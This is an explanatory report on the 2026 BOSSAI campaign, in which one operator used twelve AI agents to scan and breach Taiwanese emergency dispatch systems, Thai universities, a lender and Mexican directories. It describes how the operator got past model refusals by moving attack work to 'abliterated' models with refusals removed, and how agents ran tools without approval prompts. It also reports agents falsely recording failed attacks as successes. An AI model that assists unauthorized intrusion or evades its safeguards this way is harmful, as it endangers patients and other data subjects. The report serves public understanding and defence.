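# The BOSSAI case and other 2026 hacking campaigns attributed to single attackers using AI agents

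## What is BOSSAI, and what does an attack with AI agents involve?

BOSSAI is a system of twelve AI agents, programs built around language models, that one operator in Taiwan used to target hundreds of organizations in eleven countries in 2026. The main technical account is Acronis' *BOSSAI*, which the security company's threat research unit published on 4 November 2026. The targets ranged from emergency services and banks to universities, military systems and gambling sites. The agents collected data or gained access at only about ten organizations, in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). The data included emergency dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei. On 16 November, Taiwan's Investigation Bureau linked a system of the same name to three suspected hackers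 and to the sale of ambulance information to funeral businesses, according to 張's *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體* (2026), on the news site Newtalk. Two of the three were already in detention, but no court has convicted any of them. The three suspects are hard to reconcile with Acronis' account of a single operator.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or visit a website. An AI agent is a language model that can plan and carry out a task over many steps using tools. Ordinary software, called the harness, gives the model its tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop.

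Suppose a library wants to know which of the 3,000 web links in its catalogue no longer work. A librarian types that goal into the harness, which sends it to the model along with a list of tools for reading files, fetching web pages and running short programs. The model first outputs a plan and a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format that names a tool and its input. Here the call is to read the catalogue file. The harness recognizes the format, runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model.

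The model's next output depends on the result of its last tool call. If the catalogue is in a 1990s format, the model may write a small program to convert it. If forty links to the same site fail together, it may make a call to test them again in an hour, since the site could be down. The loop ends when the model produces a final report instead of another tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or money.

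If the librarian asks a chatbot for the same help, it returns some code. The librarian then has to save the code, run it, read the error message, paste the error back into the chat and try the corrected version. An agent does these steps itself, so the librarian doesn't need to be present. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (March 2026)* (2026), a Taiwanese government bulletin, draws the same distinction between a simple auxiliary tool and agents that complete tasks, connect to outside services and operate a computer.

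That matters for hacking because much of the work is repetitive. An attacker tries something, reads the response and tries something slightly different, thousands of times. If software can read the responses as well as make the attempts, one person may be able to attack more organizations in a given time and get further into each one.

An agent's mistakes also carry over from one step of the loop to the next. If a page loads slowly and the agent records the link as dead, the error stays unless a later step tests the link again, and by then the librarian may have deleted it. The equivalent in hacking is a false finding, in which an agent reports a vulnerability or successful break-in that does not exist. BOSSAI's agents produced many false findings and sometimes classed failed attacks as successes, according to Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026). The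 loop was also not fully automated, because the operator still passed results from one agent to another by hand.

### The software and the models

Acronis describes a system assembled from several harnesses, "MCP servers" and open-source penetration-testing platforms. None of these is criminal in itself.

MCP, or Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a small program that presents a tool in the standard form, as a list of the things it can do and the inputs each of them needs. The standard mainly reduces the number of connectors that developers have to write. Connecting five harnesses to twenty tools may take a hundred connectors without a standard, one for each pairing, but takes only twenty-five adapters with one, because each harness and each tool needs a single adapter. A hobbyist can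 therefore assemble a system that would once have taken a team of programmers, whether its tools manage a calendar or scan other people's servers.

In a penetration test, an organization hires specialists to attack its systems and report what they find. A written agreement, often an engagement letter, lists which systems they may touch. Penetration-testing platforms are software made for this work, and agentic ones come with a harness, scanning tools and instructions already set up to work together. When such a platform is open source, anyone can download it and use it against a target that has not agreed to be tested.

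The model inside the harness makes a larger difference because it determines who can intervene. A commercial model runs on its developer's computers and customers pay to use it, so every request goes through the developer's systems. The developer can train the model to decline requests that look harmful or unauthorized (called "refusal" here), and can close the account of a customer who keeps making them.

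An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the billions of numbers that training produces, anyone can download and run. An operator who runs one on their own machine has no account that a provider could close, and no outsider monitors what they do. The largest open-weight models need servers that few individuals can afford, so a person working alone usually uses a smaller one. A model can be both open-weight and commercial, since its developer may publish the parameters and also sell access. Acronis uses the term "Chinese commercial open-source models" in this sense, and found that those models also refused hacking instructions.

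Training stores a model's tendency to refuse requests in its parameters, so anyone who has the parameters can try to remove it. An abliterated model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses. The Hacker News reported that the attacking agents in BOSSAI ran almost entirely on abliterated models, after commercial models had mostly declined to help with attacks. Removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable, and Acronis judged the altered models less effective than the commercial ones and short of computing power.

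### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists divide break-ins in various ways, but four stages are enough to follow this case. First, the attacker finds targets by listing systems that respond over the internet. Second, the attacker looks for a weakness by checking which software each system runs, whether that software has known flaws, and whether the owner has left anything open. Third, the attacker uses the weakness to gain access the owner never meant to give. Fourth, the attacker copies data to a machine elsewhere. In larger intrusions, the attacker also spreads from the first machine to others inside the organization.

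The agents get data from far fewer organizations than they target. In Thailand, BOSSAI's agents selected 489 potential targets at 45 institutions and ended with data from three universities. The length of a target list is therefore a poor measure of harm, and "hundreds of organizations" refers to the targets at the start of the process.

Three common weaknesses account for much of what the agents reached:

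- An API is an interface through which one program requests data from another, and an API without a login answers anyone who knows where to send the request.
- A default password is the one a manufacturer or installer set at the beginning, which works for every outsider who can look it up or guess it until the owner changes it.
- SQL injection is a flaw in which a website passes a visitor's input to its database as part of a command, so that a visitor can make the database return records it should have kept back.

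Defenders have known for decades how to fix all three weaknesses. BOSSAI's agents found a Taipei fire department platform that showed patient data without a login, a dispatch-technology vendor whose database still had its default credentials, and a Taiwanese lender with an SQL injection flaw.

When a server has no login, the stages of an attack also merge, because anyone who finds the weakness can already read the data. Exposed data, which an outsider could read, therefore needs to be distinguished from stolen data, which someone is known to have copied. A server's owner can often establish quickly that data was exposed, but establishing that it was stolen requires logs or the attacker's own files.

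### Taiwan's 119 system and its records

Taiwan's emergency number for fire and ambulance services is 119. Residents dial it for disasters, accidents, medical emergencies and rescues. Taichung City Government's *What services does the 119 number offer the citizens?* (2019) also lists calls about snakes and bee swarms, which the fire bureau refers to the agriculture bureau. A call-taker opens a case in the dispatch system, sends a crew and follows the case until it closes.

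*調查報告*, an investigation report by Taiwan's government watchdog, the Control Yuan (監察院), describes the version of this system that the National Fire Agency developed for local fire departments. Each case includes the caller's identity and telephone number, the address, a summary of the incident and map coordinates. The agency had put the system in a low protection class, reasoning partly that it took no emergency calls itself. The Control Yuan rejected that reasoning, saying that a leak would let outsiders track emergency crews, which could be catastrophic in a natural disaster or a war.

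The Taipei records that BOSSAI's agents retrieved were less detailed than this. According to The Hacker News, they included incident times, response types, case status and street-level locations, but they did not show ambulances' live positions. Ambulance crews also create patient records, which are more intimate than dispatch records because they show what was wrong with the person who needed help. In neighbouring New Taipei, a tablet in the ambulance sends the patient's vital signs and electrocardiogram, along with the crew's assessment, to the hospital during the journey.

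An address may be all a funeral business needs. By custom, the first firm to reach a death and speak to the family tends to get the work, according to an indictment in an earlier bribery case, summarized by 監察院. Entries marked OHCA (out-of-hospital cardiac arrest) are the valuable ones because few such patients survive. Prosecutors in that case allege that funeral firms paid New Taipei firefighters NT$3,000 to NT$15,000 for each tip that led to a contract, and NT$1.54 million in all. A police officer in the same city took NT$2.34 million from one firm for similar information, and a court convicted him.

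Hackers had also served this market before BOSSAI. In March 2025, investigators searched the home of a former private ambulance driver who, according to the Kaohsiung city government, admitted breaking into dispatch systems for funeral firms. He had begun studying the systems in 2021 and eventually supplied real-time case data from 21 cities and counties, including call times, case types, addresses and coordinates. The firms paid him monthly and had staff watch the feed in shifts around the clock. Taiwan News reported that the scheme lasted more than four years. He started before anything like today's AI agents existed, so one person could already steal dispatch data across most of Taiwan without them, and any claim about what BOSSAI's agents added has to take that into account.

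### Timeline, April to November 2026

- April: The attacks on central and local fire service systems begin, by the Investigation Bureau's account. Prosecutors allege that a funeral operator was working with the hackers from the same month, and that he also bought radios set to the fire service's channels in order to listen in on dispatches, as 詹 (2026), in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*, reported for Taiwan's public broadcaster.
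- July: Hackers use AI agents against Taiwanese government agencies in an attack that is easy to confuse with this one. The digital ministry attributed it to hackers overseas, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), whereas Acronis places BOSSAI's operator in Taiwan.
- 2 September: Police in Taoyuan, a city west of Taipei, catch the funeral operator after a quarrel with a bereaved family. They suspect him of posing as someone a public agency had assigned to help, and begin tracing how he learned of deaths so quickly.
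- Autumn: Acronis' researchers examine the operator's server, observing the system's activity over 12 days. Nine of the twelve agents are active.
- 4 November: Acronis publishes its report.
- 10 to 13 November: Investigators search the suspects' homes and seize computers and telephones. The police give the dates as 10 and 12 November in 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026), while the Investigation Bureau gives 12 and 13 November.
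- 16 November: The authorities make the case public. The funeral operator and two of the alleged hackers are in detention, and the third is free on bail of NT$137,000. The Taoyuan fire department announces that it has tightened the security of its system's connections.

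## How did the twelve agents work, and what did the operator still do?

Nearly everything outsiders know about how BOSSAI worked comes from one server, the platform from which the operator ran the attacks. The operator seems to have left it open by mistake, and Acronis' researchers first took it for a misconfigured development system. According to The Hacker News, it held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's command history, hacking tools, credentials and victims' data. The agents spent much of their time looking for systems that other people had left open.

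Investigators usually start with the victim's logs, which reveal little about the attacker's plans and nothing about attempts on other organizations. The attacker's own server can provide both kinds of information. It is more informative when the attacker used agents than when a human did the hacking, because a harness normally saves the exchange between the model and its tools as text. A researcher can read the goal, each tool call, the result and how the model interpreted it, and can therefore find cases where the model reported a break-in after a tool returned an error. Acronis recorded many failures by the agents, and considers the failure rate of AI agents "severely underreported and misunderstood".

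An agent's report of a break-in doesn't prove that one happened, even if the report was found on the attacker's own server. The researchers also watched the system for only 12 days. If the Investigation Bureau is describing the same system, the attacks began in April, so agents that were idle in the autumn may have been active in the summer.

### Twelve agents, nine of them active

Acronis describes twelve agents with separate roles that sometimes overlapped. Nine were active during the period the researchers examined. Their work was of roughly four kinds:

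- Infrastructure: some agents built and maintained the machines behind the operation. Lagonsin (2026), in *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks*, lists a fleet of virtual private servers (remote computers that anyone can rent), graphics processors on the operator's premises and further rented computing power.
- Scanning: other agents looked for targets and their weaknesses.
- Tool development: agents wrote programs for use elsewhere in the operation.
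- Attack: agents tried to use the weaknesses to get in or to extract data.

Lagonsin also mentions report generation. That sounds like a clerical extra, but the reports were how work got from one agent to the next.

張 reported that the Investigation Bureau alleges the three suspects also used the virtual private servers, which were abroad, as stepping stones. A victim who traces such an attack first finds the rented server in another country and needs the hosting company's help to trace it further.

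Commercial models did more of the infrastructure and coding work, and after they refused requests, altered local models did most of the attacking. The number of models involved is slightly unclear. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarizes a second Acronis report, which mentions "more than 10 AI models", while the first describes twelve agents. These figures can both be right because two agents can run on the same model, and an operator can swap the model inside an agent without changing its tools or instructions.

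The operator could use the messaging apps WeChat and LINE to assign tasks, monitor the agents and direct several operations at once. Once an agent had a task, it repeatedly called tools and acted on the results by itself. Many harnesses ask the user to approve a risky tool call before running it. In BOSSAI, several tools ran without asking for approval, within the permissions the operator had granted, and the models also had instructions not to bother the operator.

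Pogorelec also describes a set of reusable instructions that carried procedures and details about targets from one campaign to the next. A language model retains nothing between sessions unless the harness supplies it again as text, so these instructions would have saved the operator from explaining everything again. They could also have preserved errors, since a wrong detail about a target, once written into the instructions, would reappear at the start of every later task.

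### Is it a mesh?

BOSSAI's twelve agents did not communicate with one another. Instead, the operator copied one agent's output and pasted it into another. Acronis calls the system a "mesh", although in computer networking that term describes devices that connect directly to one another.

The agents formed a star with the operator at the center, so the system lacked the main advantage of a mesh, which is that it doesn't depend on a single point. While the operator slept, an agent could continue its current task, but no one would pass on its results until morning.

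Acronis uses the word more loosely, for a group of agents "working together to achieve compromise". That is a fair description of the purpose, since a scanning agent's results did end up in an attacking agent's input, but it is misleading about the mechanism. The MCP servers don't make it accurate either, because two agents that use the same scanner still can't access each other's conclusions unless someone builds a way to pass them on.

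*Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, covers the July attack on Taiwanese government agencies. According to Dream, the Israeli AI firm that discovered the attack, the hackers' system used open-source agents to automate and coordinate much of the intrusion, including planning where to attack next. The word "mesh" would suit that system better. Some experts called the attack fully autonomous, but Taiwan's digital ministry said the hackers combined agents with conventional operations.

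Acronis also introduces the term "AI-augmented threat actor", or AAT. ("Threat actor" is the security industry's term for whoever is behind an attack.) The company's researchers, whom Lagonsin quotes, hold that AI "doesn't necessarily make an attacker more sophisticated" but can give a single person much greater reach and capacity. AAT describes a person using AI, so it fits what was on the server better than "mesh" does. It also fits better than the Investigation Bureau's phrase, which translates as "AI automated attack system" and leaves out the person doing the pasting.

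### The work left to the operator

Together, the accounts suggest roughly this sequence. The operator gives a scanning agent a task, and the agent produces a report. The operator reads it, picks out something promising and pastes the report into an attacking agent. If that agent runs on a commercial model and the model refuses, the operator moves the job to a local one. If the attack needs a program that doesn't exist yet, a coding agent may write it, and the operator transfers that too. At the end, the operator has to check whether the agent really obtained what it reported, because no one else is available to do it.

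It is less clear who chose the targets. The Hacker News reports that the agents selected the 489 potential targets in Thailand. Lagonsin says the operator used search tools to find hundreds of candidates, then prioritized those most likely to be vulnerable. These accounts could both be true, since the operator may have asked for a list that the agents compiled. Crediting only the agents or only the operator can therefore obscure how much of the work a human directed and how much was automated.

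The agents had great freedom within a task but no way to pass anything on when it ended, so the operator copied text between programs. This was an odd use of the operator's attention, because software can easily do that copying. A knowledgeable person adds the most by judging whether a finding is real or whether an unexpected target is worth pursuing, yet the operator had told the agents not to ask. The reason may have been convenience, since BOSSAI combined several harnesses, and pasting needs no engineering, whereas a shared channel between them has to be built and maintained.

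Pasting a report from one agent to another takes time and can also spread errors. A report contains the first agent's conclusions, often without the tool results behind them, so the second agent can't easily tell what the first tested from what it guessed. Models also tend to accept what their operator gives them as background, so the second agent may rely on a false finding. The operator handles every report and could catch these errors, but only by reading the reports carefully.

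Other attackers have also combined manual and automated work. *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's analysis for the security company Bitdefender, describes a ransomware attack (one that locks the victim's files and demands payment) as carried out partly by a human and partly by an AI agent working in a loop. It was the first such hybrid that Baciu's team had investigated.

### How the agents failed

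Reyes (2026), in *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records*, calls the agents noisy and error-prone, partly because they had no confirmed access at most of their targets. That is weak evidence, because human hackers also fail at most targets. The cases in which an agent's report was false are stronger evidence.

At Taiwan's national disaster-response center, a scanning tool falsely reported a critical flaw in Apache, a widely used web server program. The flaw would have let an outsider run their own code on the machine. Ordinary scanners can make this kind of error because they often infer a flaw from the version number a server displays, which may stay the same after the owner repairs the flaw.

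Language models also introduce errors. A model produces text that resembles its training data, and published security reports nearly always contain a vulnerability, so a model asked to write up a scan that found little may invent findings. Acronis associates such hallucinations with lower-tier models, especially when they handle large amounts of data.

According to Lagonsin, over half of the flaws that one of BOSSAI's penetration-testing tools rated as high or critical were false alarms. That makes the findings hard to act on, but the tool wasn't necessarily unusually bad. Almost any tool will produce many false alarms when an attacker scans widely with no particular reason to expect a flaw in any given place. Suppose that 10 systems out of 1,000 have a certain flaw, and a tool detects nine of them but wrongly flags one in fifty of the sound systems. It will report nine real flaws and about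 twenty false ones, so more than two thirds of its alarms will be false even though it is right about 98% of the systems.

Legitimate users have similar trouble. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, reports that AI tools for checking applications seldom agreed with one another. Low agreement doesn't by itself show which tools are wrong, since each might be finding different real flaws. There is also evidence of the opposite error. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools*, describes a survey in which over three quarters of security professionals said their AI scanning tools had missed critical flaws. BOSSAI's altered models sometimes missed targets too, and the operator would have had little chance of noticing because the report would contain nothing to check about a missed target.

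Some agents also recorded failed attempts as successes. Failure can be hard to detect because a site may respond to a wrong password with a normal-looking page, and a protective filter may return the same page whatever the visitor sends. The agent has to infer the result from the text. The model that made the attempt usually also judges whether it succeeded, without an independent check.

Such mistakes can accumulate over long runs. An agent that gets 98 steps in 100 right will complete 10 steps without an error about 82% of the time, but 50 steps only about 36% of the time. Real agents do better when they notice and correct errors, and worse when an early error misdirects all the later steps. A person who checked every ten steps would catch many of the errors while they were still easy to fix, but the instructions given to BOSSAI's agents discouraged such checks.

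Limited memory is another likely cause. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and a long window needs a lot of memory on the graphics processor. Acronis found that the local models were short of computing resources. When a run outgrows the window, the harness has to drop or summarize earlier text. "The test returned an error, possibly a timeout" can shrink to "tested", and a later step may proceed as if the test had worked. Acronis doesn't trace individual errors in BOSSAI to this, but it is a common way for long runs to go wrong.

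A stronger model would probably have made fewer things up. But ReversingLabs' *Why the smartest LLMs are not-so-smart pen testers*, which covers a benchmark of eight leading AI systems, concludes that an intelligent model still needs a good harness to supply it with context. In BOSSAI, the operator supplied much of the context by pasting in reports, and a stronger model would have started from the same reports.

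Acronis found that the agents at times produced more data than one operator could handle. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, an article on automated attack frameworks, attributes their results to persistence and volume, meaning many varied attempts, with follow-ups that change as the agent goes along. Every attempt produces more output to review. In a hypothetical case, nine agents that each finish a report every half hour write 18 an hour, while an operator who needs five minutes per report reads 12. After an eight-hour day, 48 reports are waiting, and the agents add another 288 by the next morning. Any operator whose agents write faster than they can read ends up skimming, and so accepts false findings and misses real ones.

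During a search related to Mexico, an agent found a networked computer belonging to the Honduran military and dropped it as out of scope. Acronis, which describes the target as a military base, counts it among the potentially lucrative targets that the agents passed over because they had too much autonomy and instructions not to bother the operator.

In penetration testing, the "scope" is the list of systems that the client's agreement permits testers to attack. BOSSAI used software made for testers, which may well include instructions to stay within scope. The agent may therefore have been applying a rule meant for lawful work to an operation that had no client and no permission. Or it may have taken the word "Mexico" literally. A junior employee would probably have asked the boss, but the agent decided without consulting the operator.

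Acronis also warns of scope drift, in which an unsupervised agent wanders from its assignment. An agent looking for one organization's servers might follow a link to a supplier, then to the supplier's other customers, each step reasonable given the last. The Honduran episode began with a slight drift, when a search about Mexico turned up a machine in another country, but the agent corrected course. That was the right result if the operator wanted only Mexican targets, but a missed opportunity if the aim was to break into as many places as possible, which is how Acronis reads the campaign. Nothing in the published accounts shows that the agent could have got into the machine.

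## What did the agents reach, and what was taken?

As far as the published accounts show, most of BOSSAI's targets, like the Honduran computer, lost no data. It helps to separate four levels:

- Targeted: the organization is on a list of candidates, or the operator has named it in a task.
- Scanned: an agent has sent requests to one of its systems to look for a way in, for example by checking which software it runs or by guessing passwords.
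- Accessed: an agent has got into a system, or opened records, that the owner meant to keep from outsiders.
- Data taken: a copy of the owner's data has reached the attacker's machine.

The operator targeted hundreds of organizations, and The Hacker News counted about ten where agents accessed systems or collected data. It is unclear how many of the others an agent scanned.

The figure of "about ten" combines the last two levels, and the individual cases roughly match it. The agents got into four systems in Taiwan. Adding three Thai universities and one or two Mexican phone directories makes eight or nine. The agents also confirmed a flaw at two more Thai universities, though no theft there is confirmed. Including those two makes ten or eleven. The total also depends on what counts as one organization, since Taipei's fire department may run two of the four Taiwanese systems.

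### Taiwan

Taiwan was by far the heaviest target. The table combines the results that The Hacker News and Lagonsin give for it.

| Target | What the agents did | Highest confirmed level |
|---|---|---|
| Taipei's 119 dispatch system | Retrieved case records for seven districts through an API | Data taken |
| Taipei fire department's patient platform | Found patient data that opened without a login | Accessed (accounts differ on theft) |
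| Dispatch-technology vendor | Entered a database with its default credentials | Accessed |
| Emergency management information system | Found an encryption key in the website's public code | Scanned |
| National disaster-response center | Reported a critical flaw that did not exist | Scanned |
| National Fire Agency's login portal | Tried to guess logins | Scanned |
| Fire-department systems in five cities | Identified the software they run | Scanned |
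| Lending firm | Extracted account information through SQL injection | Data taken |

At the vendor, the default credentials let the agents read at least 18 database tables. The agents also tried and failed to plant a program that would have let them run commands on the server, and they had no confirmed control of the machine. Neither article describes the contents of the tables or mentions any copying.

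The emergency management system is a borderline case. The site's public code, which every visitor's browser downloads, included a key that unlocked its session cookies, the small pieces of data that a site uses to recognize a logged-in user. The agents could read an administrator's identity in those cookies. The owner didn't mean to reveal this, but knowing who the administrator is doesn't let anyone log in as that person, and Acronis confirmed no compromise.

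The lending firm's website was vulnerable to SQL injection at 16 points. An attacker would have needed only one, so the number reflects how the firm built its site more than the agents' skill.

Taiwanese authorities describe a deeper intrusion at the National Fire Agency than Acronis does. Acronis did not confirm any access to the agency's login portal. According to 報新聞, police allege that the suspects entered the agency's and Taoyuan fire department's rescue and ambulance systems and obtained the time, place and type of emergency calls in real time. 詹 gave much the same account for the public broadcaster, but both reports are based on the same investigation, so neither independently confirms the other.

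Both versions could be true. An attacker who fails to get in through a login portal may still get data through a connection between two systems. Taoyuan's fire department responded by changing the security of such connections, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The two versions also cover different periods, since the authorities allege attacks starting in April, months before Acronis' 12 days of observation. The Hacker News doesn't name the five cities whose fire-department systems the agents scanned, so it's unclear whether Taoyuan is among them.

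### Exposed or stolen?

The most sensitive records in the case are on the Taipei patient platform and include electrocardiogram readings, vital signs and ambulance video. The Hacker News dates the data to 2018. It is uncertain whether the operator has a copy.

In its summary, Acronis reports "confirmed data exfiltration of medical data and PII" (personally identifiable information) from universities and emergency services providers. According to The Hacker News, however, the company's detailed account of the patient platform describes exposure but not theft. Lagonsin's article first lists emergency patient care records under confirmed theft, but later describes a platform that exposed them without requiring credentials.

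The summary may be imprecise, or "medical data" might refer to the dispatch records, which the agents did copy and which show what type of response each case received. A few patients' records could also have reached the operator's server even if nobody set out to download the whole collection. To confirm that patient records open without a login, an agent has to open one, and the harness then usually saves what came back.

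The detailed account deserves more weight because it covers only this platform, while the summary covers several breaches in one sentence. Based on the detailed account, the patient data was exposed, but its theft is unconfirmed. Acronis could probably clarify this, because the operator's server held victims' data and any patient files there would prove copying. A lack of patient files there would be weaker evidence against copying, because the operator also rented other servers.

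The platform's own access logs, if the fire department kept them, would be better evidence. They could show how much data left the platform and whether other outsiders had found it, possibly before BOSSAI's agents did.

### Thailand as a funnel

Thailand is the only country for which the accounts give a count at nearly every level:

- The agents selected 489 potential targets at 45 institutions.
- They confirmed an SQL injection flaw at five universities.
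- They took data from three of the five.

The agents stole from three of the 45 institutions, or about 7%. SpringNews' *BOSSAI แฮกเกอร์คุม AI 12 ตัวโจมตีทั่วโลก* (2026), which draws on Thailand's national cybersecurity agency, describes the figure of 489 as a count of the universities' systems and connection points, not of organizations. That is about eleven per institution. If each theft came through a single system, the agents succeeded at about 0.6% of the 489.

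Of the two percentages, the 7% is closer to a university's risk of losing data, because one weak system out of eleven is enough. It still isn't the risk for a typical Thai university, because the operator prioritized the targets that seemed most vulnerable. That also means some of the 489 targets may never have faced an actual attack. A success rate per attempt would be a better measure of the agents, but it can't be calculated from the accounts.

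SpringNews reports that it is still unconfirmed whether data was stolen from the other two universities. If it was stolen from both, the share at the last step would rise from 7% to 11%.

At one university the agents extracted an administrator table with 2,563 rows, and at the others they took student information. Few universities have 2,563 administrators, so the table probably includes ordinary staff accounts, old accounts or duplicates. Neither account of the attacks gives the number of students affected.

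### Mexico

The largest set of records came from Mexico and may have involved the least hacking. Lagonsin describes an operator-built directory of residents in several cities and affluent neighborhoods, with about 206,800 phone records that included names, addresses and postal codes. Roughly 124,000 more records came from a directory website in a separate effort.

The two sets total about 331,000 records, though the number of people could be much lower if the sets overlap. The second set was scraped from a phone directory, meaning software visited the site's pages one after another and saved what they showed. Scraping a directory that people use to look up numbers may violate the site's terms or a privacy law without involving a break-in.

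The four levels fit this case badly. The operator certainly took data, but the agents may never have accessed anything its owner meant to keep private. Ranking BOSSAI's results by number of records would put Mexico first, above the Taipei dispatch system, which the agents should never have been able to read.

### Why there is no overall success rate

The published figures are too vague to calculate BOSSAI's success rate precisely. Ten out of "hundreds" of organizations is 5% if "hundreds" means 200, but about 1% if it means 900.

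The count of ten is also uncertain, for the reasons above. Counting only organizations that lost data would give about six or seven: the Taipei dispatch system, the lender, three universities and the Mexican directories. Including every confirmed flaw would give a higher number. Some successes could also be missing, if the operator deleted the files or kept them on another machine.

An organization counts as targeted whether it only appeared in a search result or an agent attacked it for a week. The Thai share of 7% is above the range of 1% to 5%, which could mean that the agents did unusually well against universities. It could equally mean that the Thai count covers only institutions that an agent scanned, while "hundreds" includes many that it only listed.

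### What someone could do with the records

The number of records taken was modest. 謝 (2026), in *數發部：AI助駭客網攻 十多家企業共800萬筆個資外洩*, quotes a Taiwanese cybersecurity official's estimate that recent AI-assisted attacks had leaked about 8 million records from more than ten companies. The harm from BOSSAI depends more on the kind of records taken than on how many there were.

Dispatch records are useful to funeral businesses only briefly, but old ones can still harm the people in them. The Hacker News lists no names among the fields in the Taipei records. Even so, a neighbor who remembers an ambulance on a certain night could match the street and time to a case and learn what type of response it needed.

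Patient records can stay useful to an attacker longer than passwords because a patient can't change a heart condition after a leak. Ambulance video may also show a face or the inside of a home. Someone with such files could try to blackmail patients or their families, though there are no reports of anyone doing so.

The most likely danger to the lender's customers is a phone scam, in which a caller who knows they have an account convincingly poses as the lender and asks for a payment or a password. Lagonsin also describes a mobile payment service that let users link a card even when they entered the wrong security code. The code is supposed to show that the user has the card, so a thief who had only the other card details might have been able to link someone else's card. The article does not report any resulting fraud.

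SpringNews warns that leaks of student data and administrators' passwords can lead to impersonation, call-center scams and access to further systems. An attacker can use student records to deceive students, but leaked administrator accounts are more serious because a working login might let the attacker alter the university's data. It isn't clear whether the 2,563 rows contained usable passwords. Many sites store passwords only in scrambled form, which an attacker has to crack first.

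The vendor's database could matter for similar reasons, because a dispatch technology supplier may hold technical details about its fire department customers. In Mexico, the danger comes from having the entries in one list, sorted by wealthy neighborhood, with a phone number beside each name and address, even though most of the individual entries may already have been public.

### Have the victims been told?

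The Hacker News found nothing in Acronis' report about whether anyone had told the affected organizations or Taiwan's authorities, or whether outsiders could still reach the exposed data. Security companies often warn victims privately before they publish, so Acronis may have done so without mentioning it.

Some organizations did learn of the attacks. 張 reported that Taoyuan's fire department acted after receiving a tip, but didn't identify the tip's source. The department has since said it will watch for abnormal logins and commission regular penetration tests. Within about a week of Acronis' report, Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, issued general advice to all organizations on closing such weaknesses. The advice didn't include notices to individual students that their data had leaked.

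In Taiwan, government agencies and certain other bodies under the Cyber Security Management Act must report an incident within one hour, according to 謝. Companies outside the act report leaks of personal data to their industry's regulator. The city systems would presumably fall under the one-hour rule, and the lender may fall under its regulator's rules. But an organization can only report an incident it has noticed, and an agent reading a page that requires no login may not trigger any alarm.

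A report to the government also doesn't notify the people in the records. The official 謝 quotes urged companies to notify their users after a leak, but none of The Hacker News, Lagonsin and SpringNews mentions a notice to any patient, borrower or student. The Mexican households are the least likely to receive one, because the operator of a directory website might not consider the copying of public pages a breach.

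## Was BOSSAI the work of one person?

Acronis' researchers are highly confident that one person ran BOSSAI from Hualien City, on Taiwan's east coast, The Hacker News reported on 9 November. A week later, the Investigation Bureau said that three people had set the system up. Both accounts could be partly right, because Acronis started with a server and traced its victims, while the Taiwanese police started with a funeral operator who learned of deaths suspiciously fast and traced the source of his information.

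### The evidence for one operator

A server like the one Acronis examined usually records the internet address behind each login, so an attacker who forgets to hide that address even once can reveal which city they are in. Whoever ran BOSSAI left the entire attack platform open to strangers and could easily have made that mistake too.

It is harder to tell how many people used the server, because software records accounts, and several people sharing a password look like one user. Still, people who work together tend to leave traces, such as messages to each other, different habits of phrasing, or two sessions open at the same time. Acronis had the command history and the agents' conversations, which gave it a lot of typing to compare. The working habits it describes also suggest one person. A team would probably have divided up the reports that overwhelmed the operator, and would have had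 more reason to build a shared channel between the agents than to keep pasting text by hand.

This is good evidence about who was at the keyboard during the 12 days of observation, but much weaker evidence that nobody else was involved. A partner who found customers or collected money would have had no reason to log in.

Acronis was also unsure whether the attacker had any specific goal beyond breaking into as many organizations as possible. Its summary says this was "presumably to monetize the activity", while its introduction describes "persistent espionage campaigns". The researchers would hardly have been unsure about the goal if they had found correspondence with funeral businesses on the server, so any sales probably took place somewhere they couldn't see.

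Lagonsin still described a single operator on 18 November, two days after the authorities announced three suspects. The article reports Acronis' research, so it isn't an independent assessment.

### From a funeral dispute to the searches

The criminal case began with a drug arrest. On 2 September, police in Taoyuan responded to a quarrel between the funeral operator and a bereaved family. They searched the operator and arrested him after finding a vape cartridge containing etomidate, an anesthetic that Taiwan controls as a narcotic, according to 詹. His company was not legally registered, and police suspect he charged families high fees and then failed to provide what he had promised, 報新聞 reported.

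Taoyuan prosecutors then set up a joint team of local police, the Investigation Bureau's cybersecurity unit and its Taoyuan office to find out where he got his information. The team compared records of abnormal connections to the rescue systems with traces of internet use and other digital evidence. After more than two months, this led them to three men with IT backgrounds and to a dealer in second-hand radio equipment.

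The police arrested all four men and questioned two witnesses. According to 張, the Investigation Bureau said eight teams searched homes in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan. The police and the Bureau date the searches differently, but this is probably unimportant. The police count includes the radio dealer, while the Bureau lists only the three hackers, so the earliest search, on 10 November, may have been of the dealer's home.

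The suspected offenses fall under the Telecommunications Act, the Criminal Code's provisions on computer crime and the Personal Data Protection Act. A court ordered two of the alleged hackers detained but refused to detain the radio dealer. Some reports put the number of people in detention at two and others at three, which includes the funeral operator.

A Taiwanese court can detain a suspect before indictment only on strong suspicion and for a further reason, such as a risk that the suspect will flee or tamper with evidence. This detention can last two months, and the court can extend it once by another two. If the two men stay in custody, prosecutors have until about mid-March 2027 to indict them.

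The court also barred the two from contact with outsiders. Judges normally do this to stop suspects from coordinating with accomplices or witnesses, so the court evidently took the possibility of accomplices seriously. But at this stage a judge only has to decide whether the suspicion is strong.

### The sale to funeral businesses

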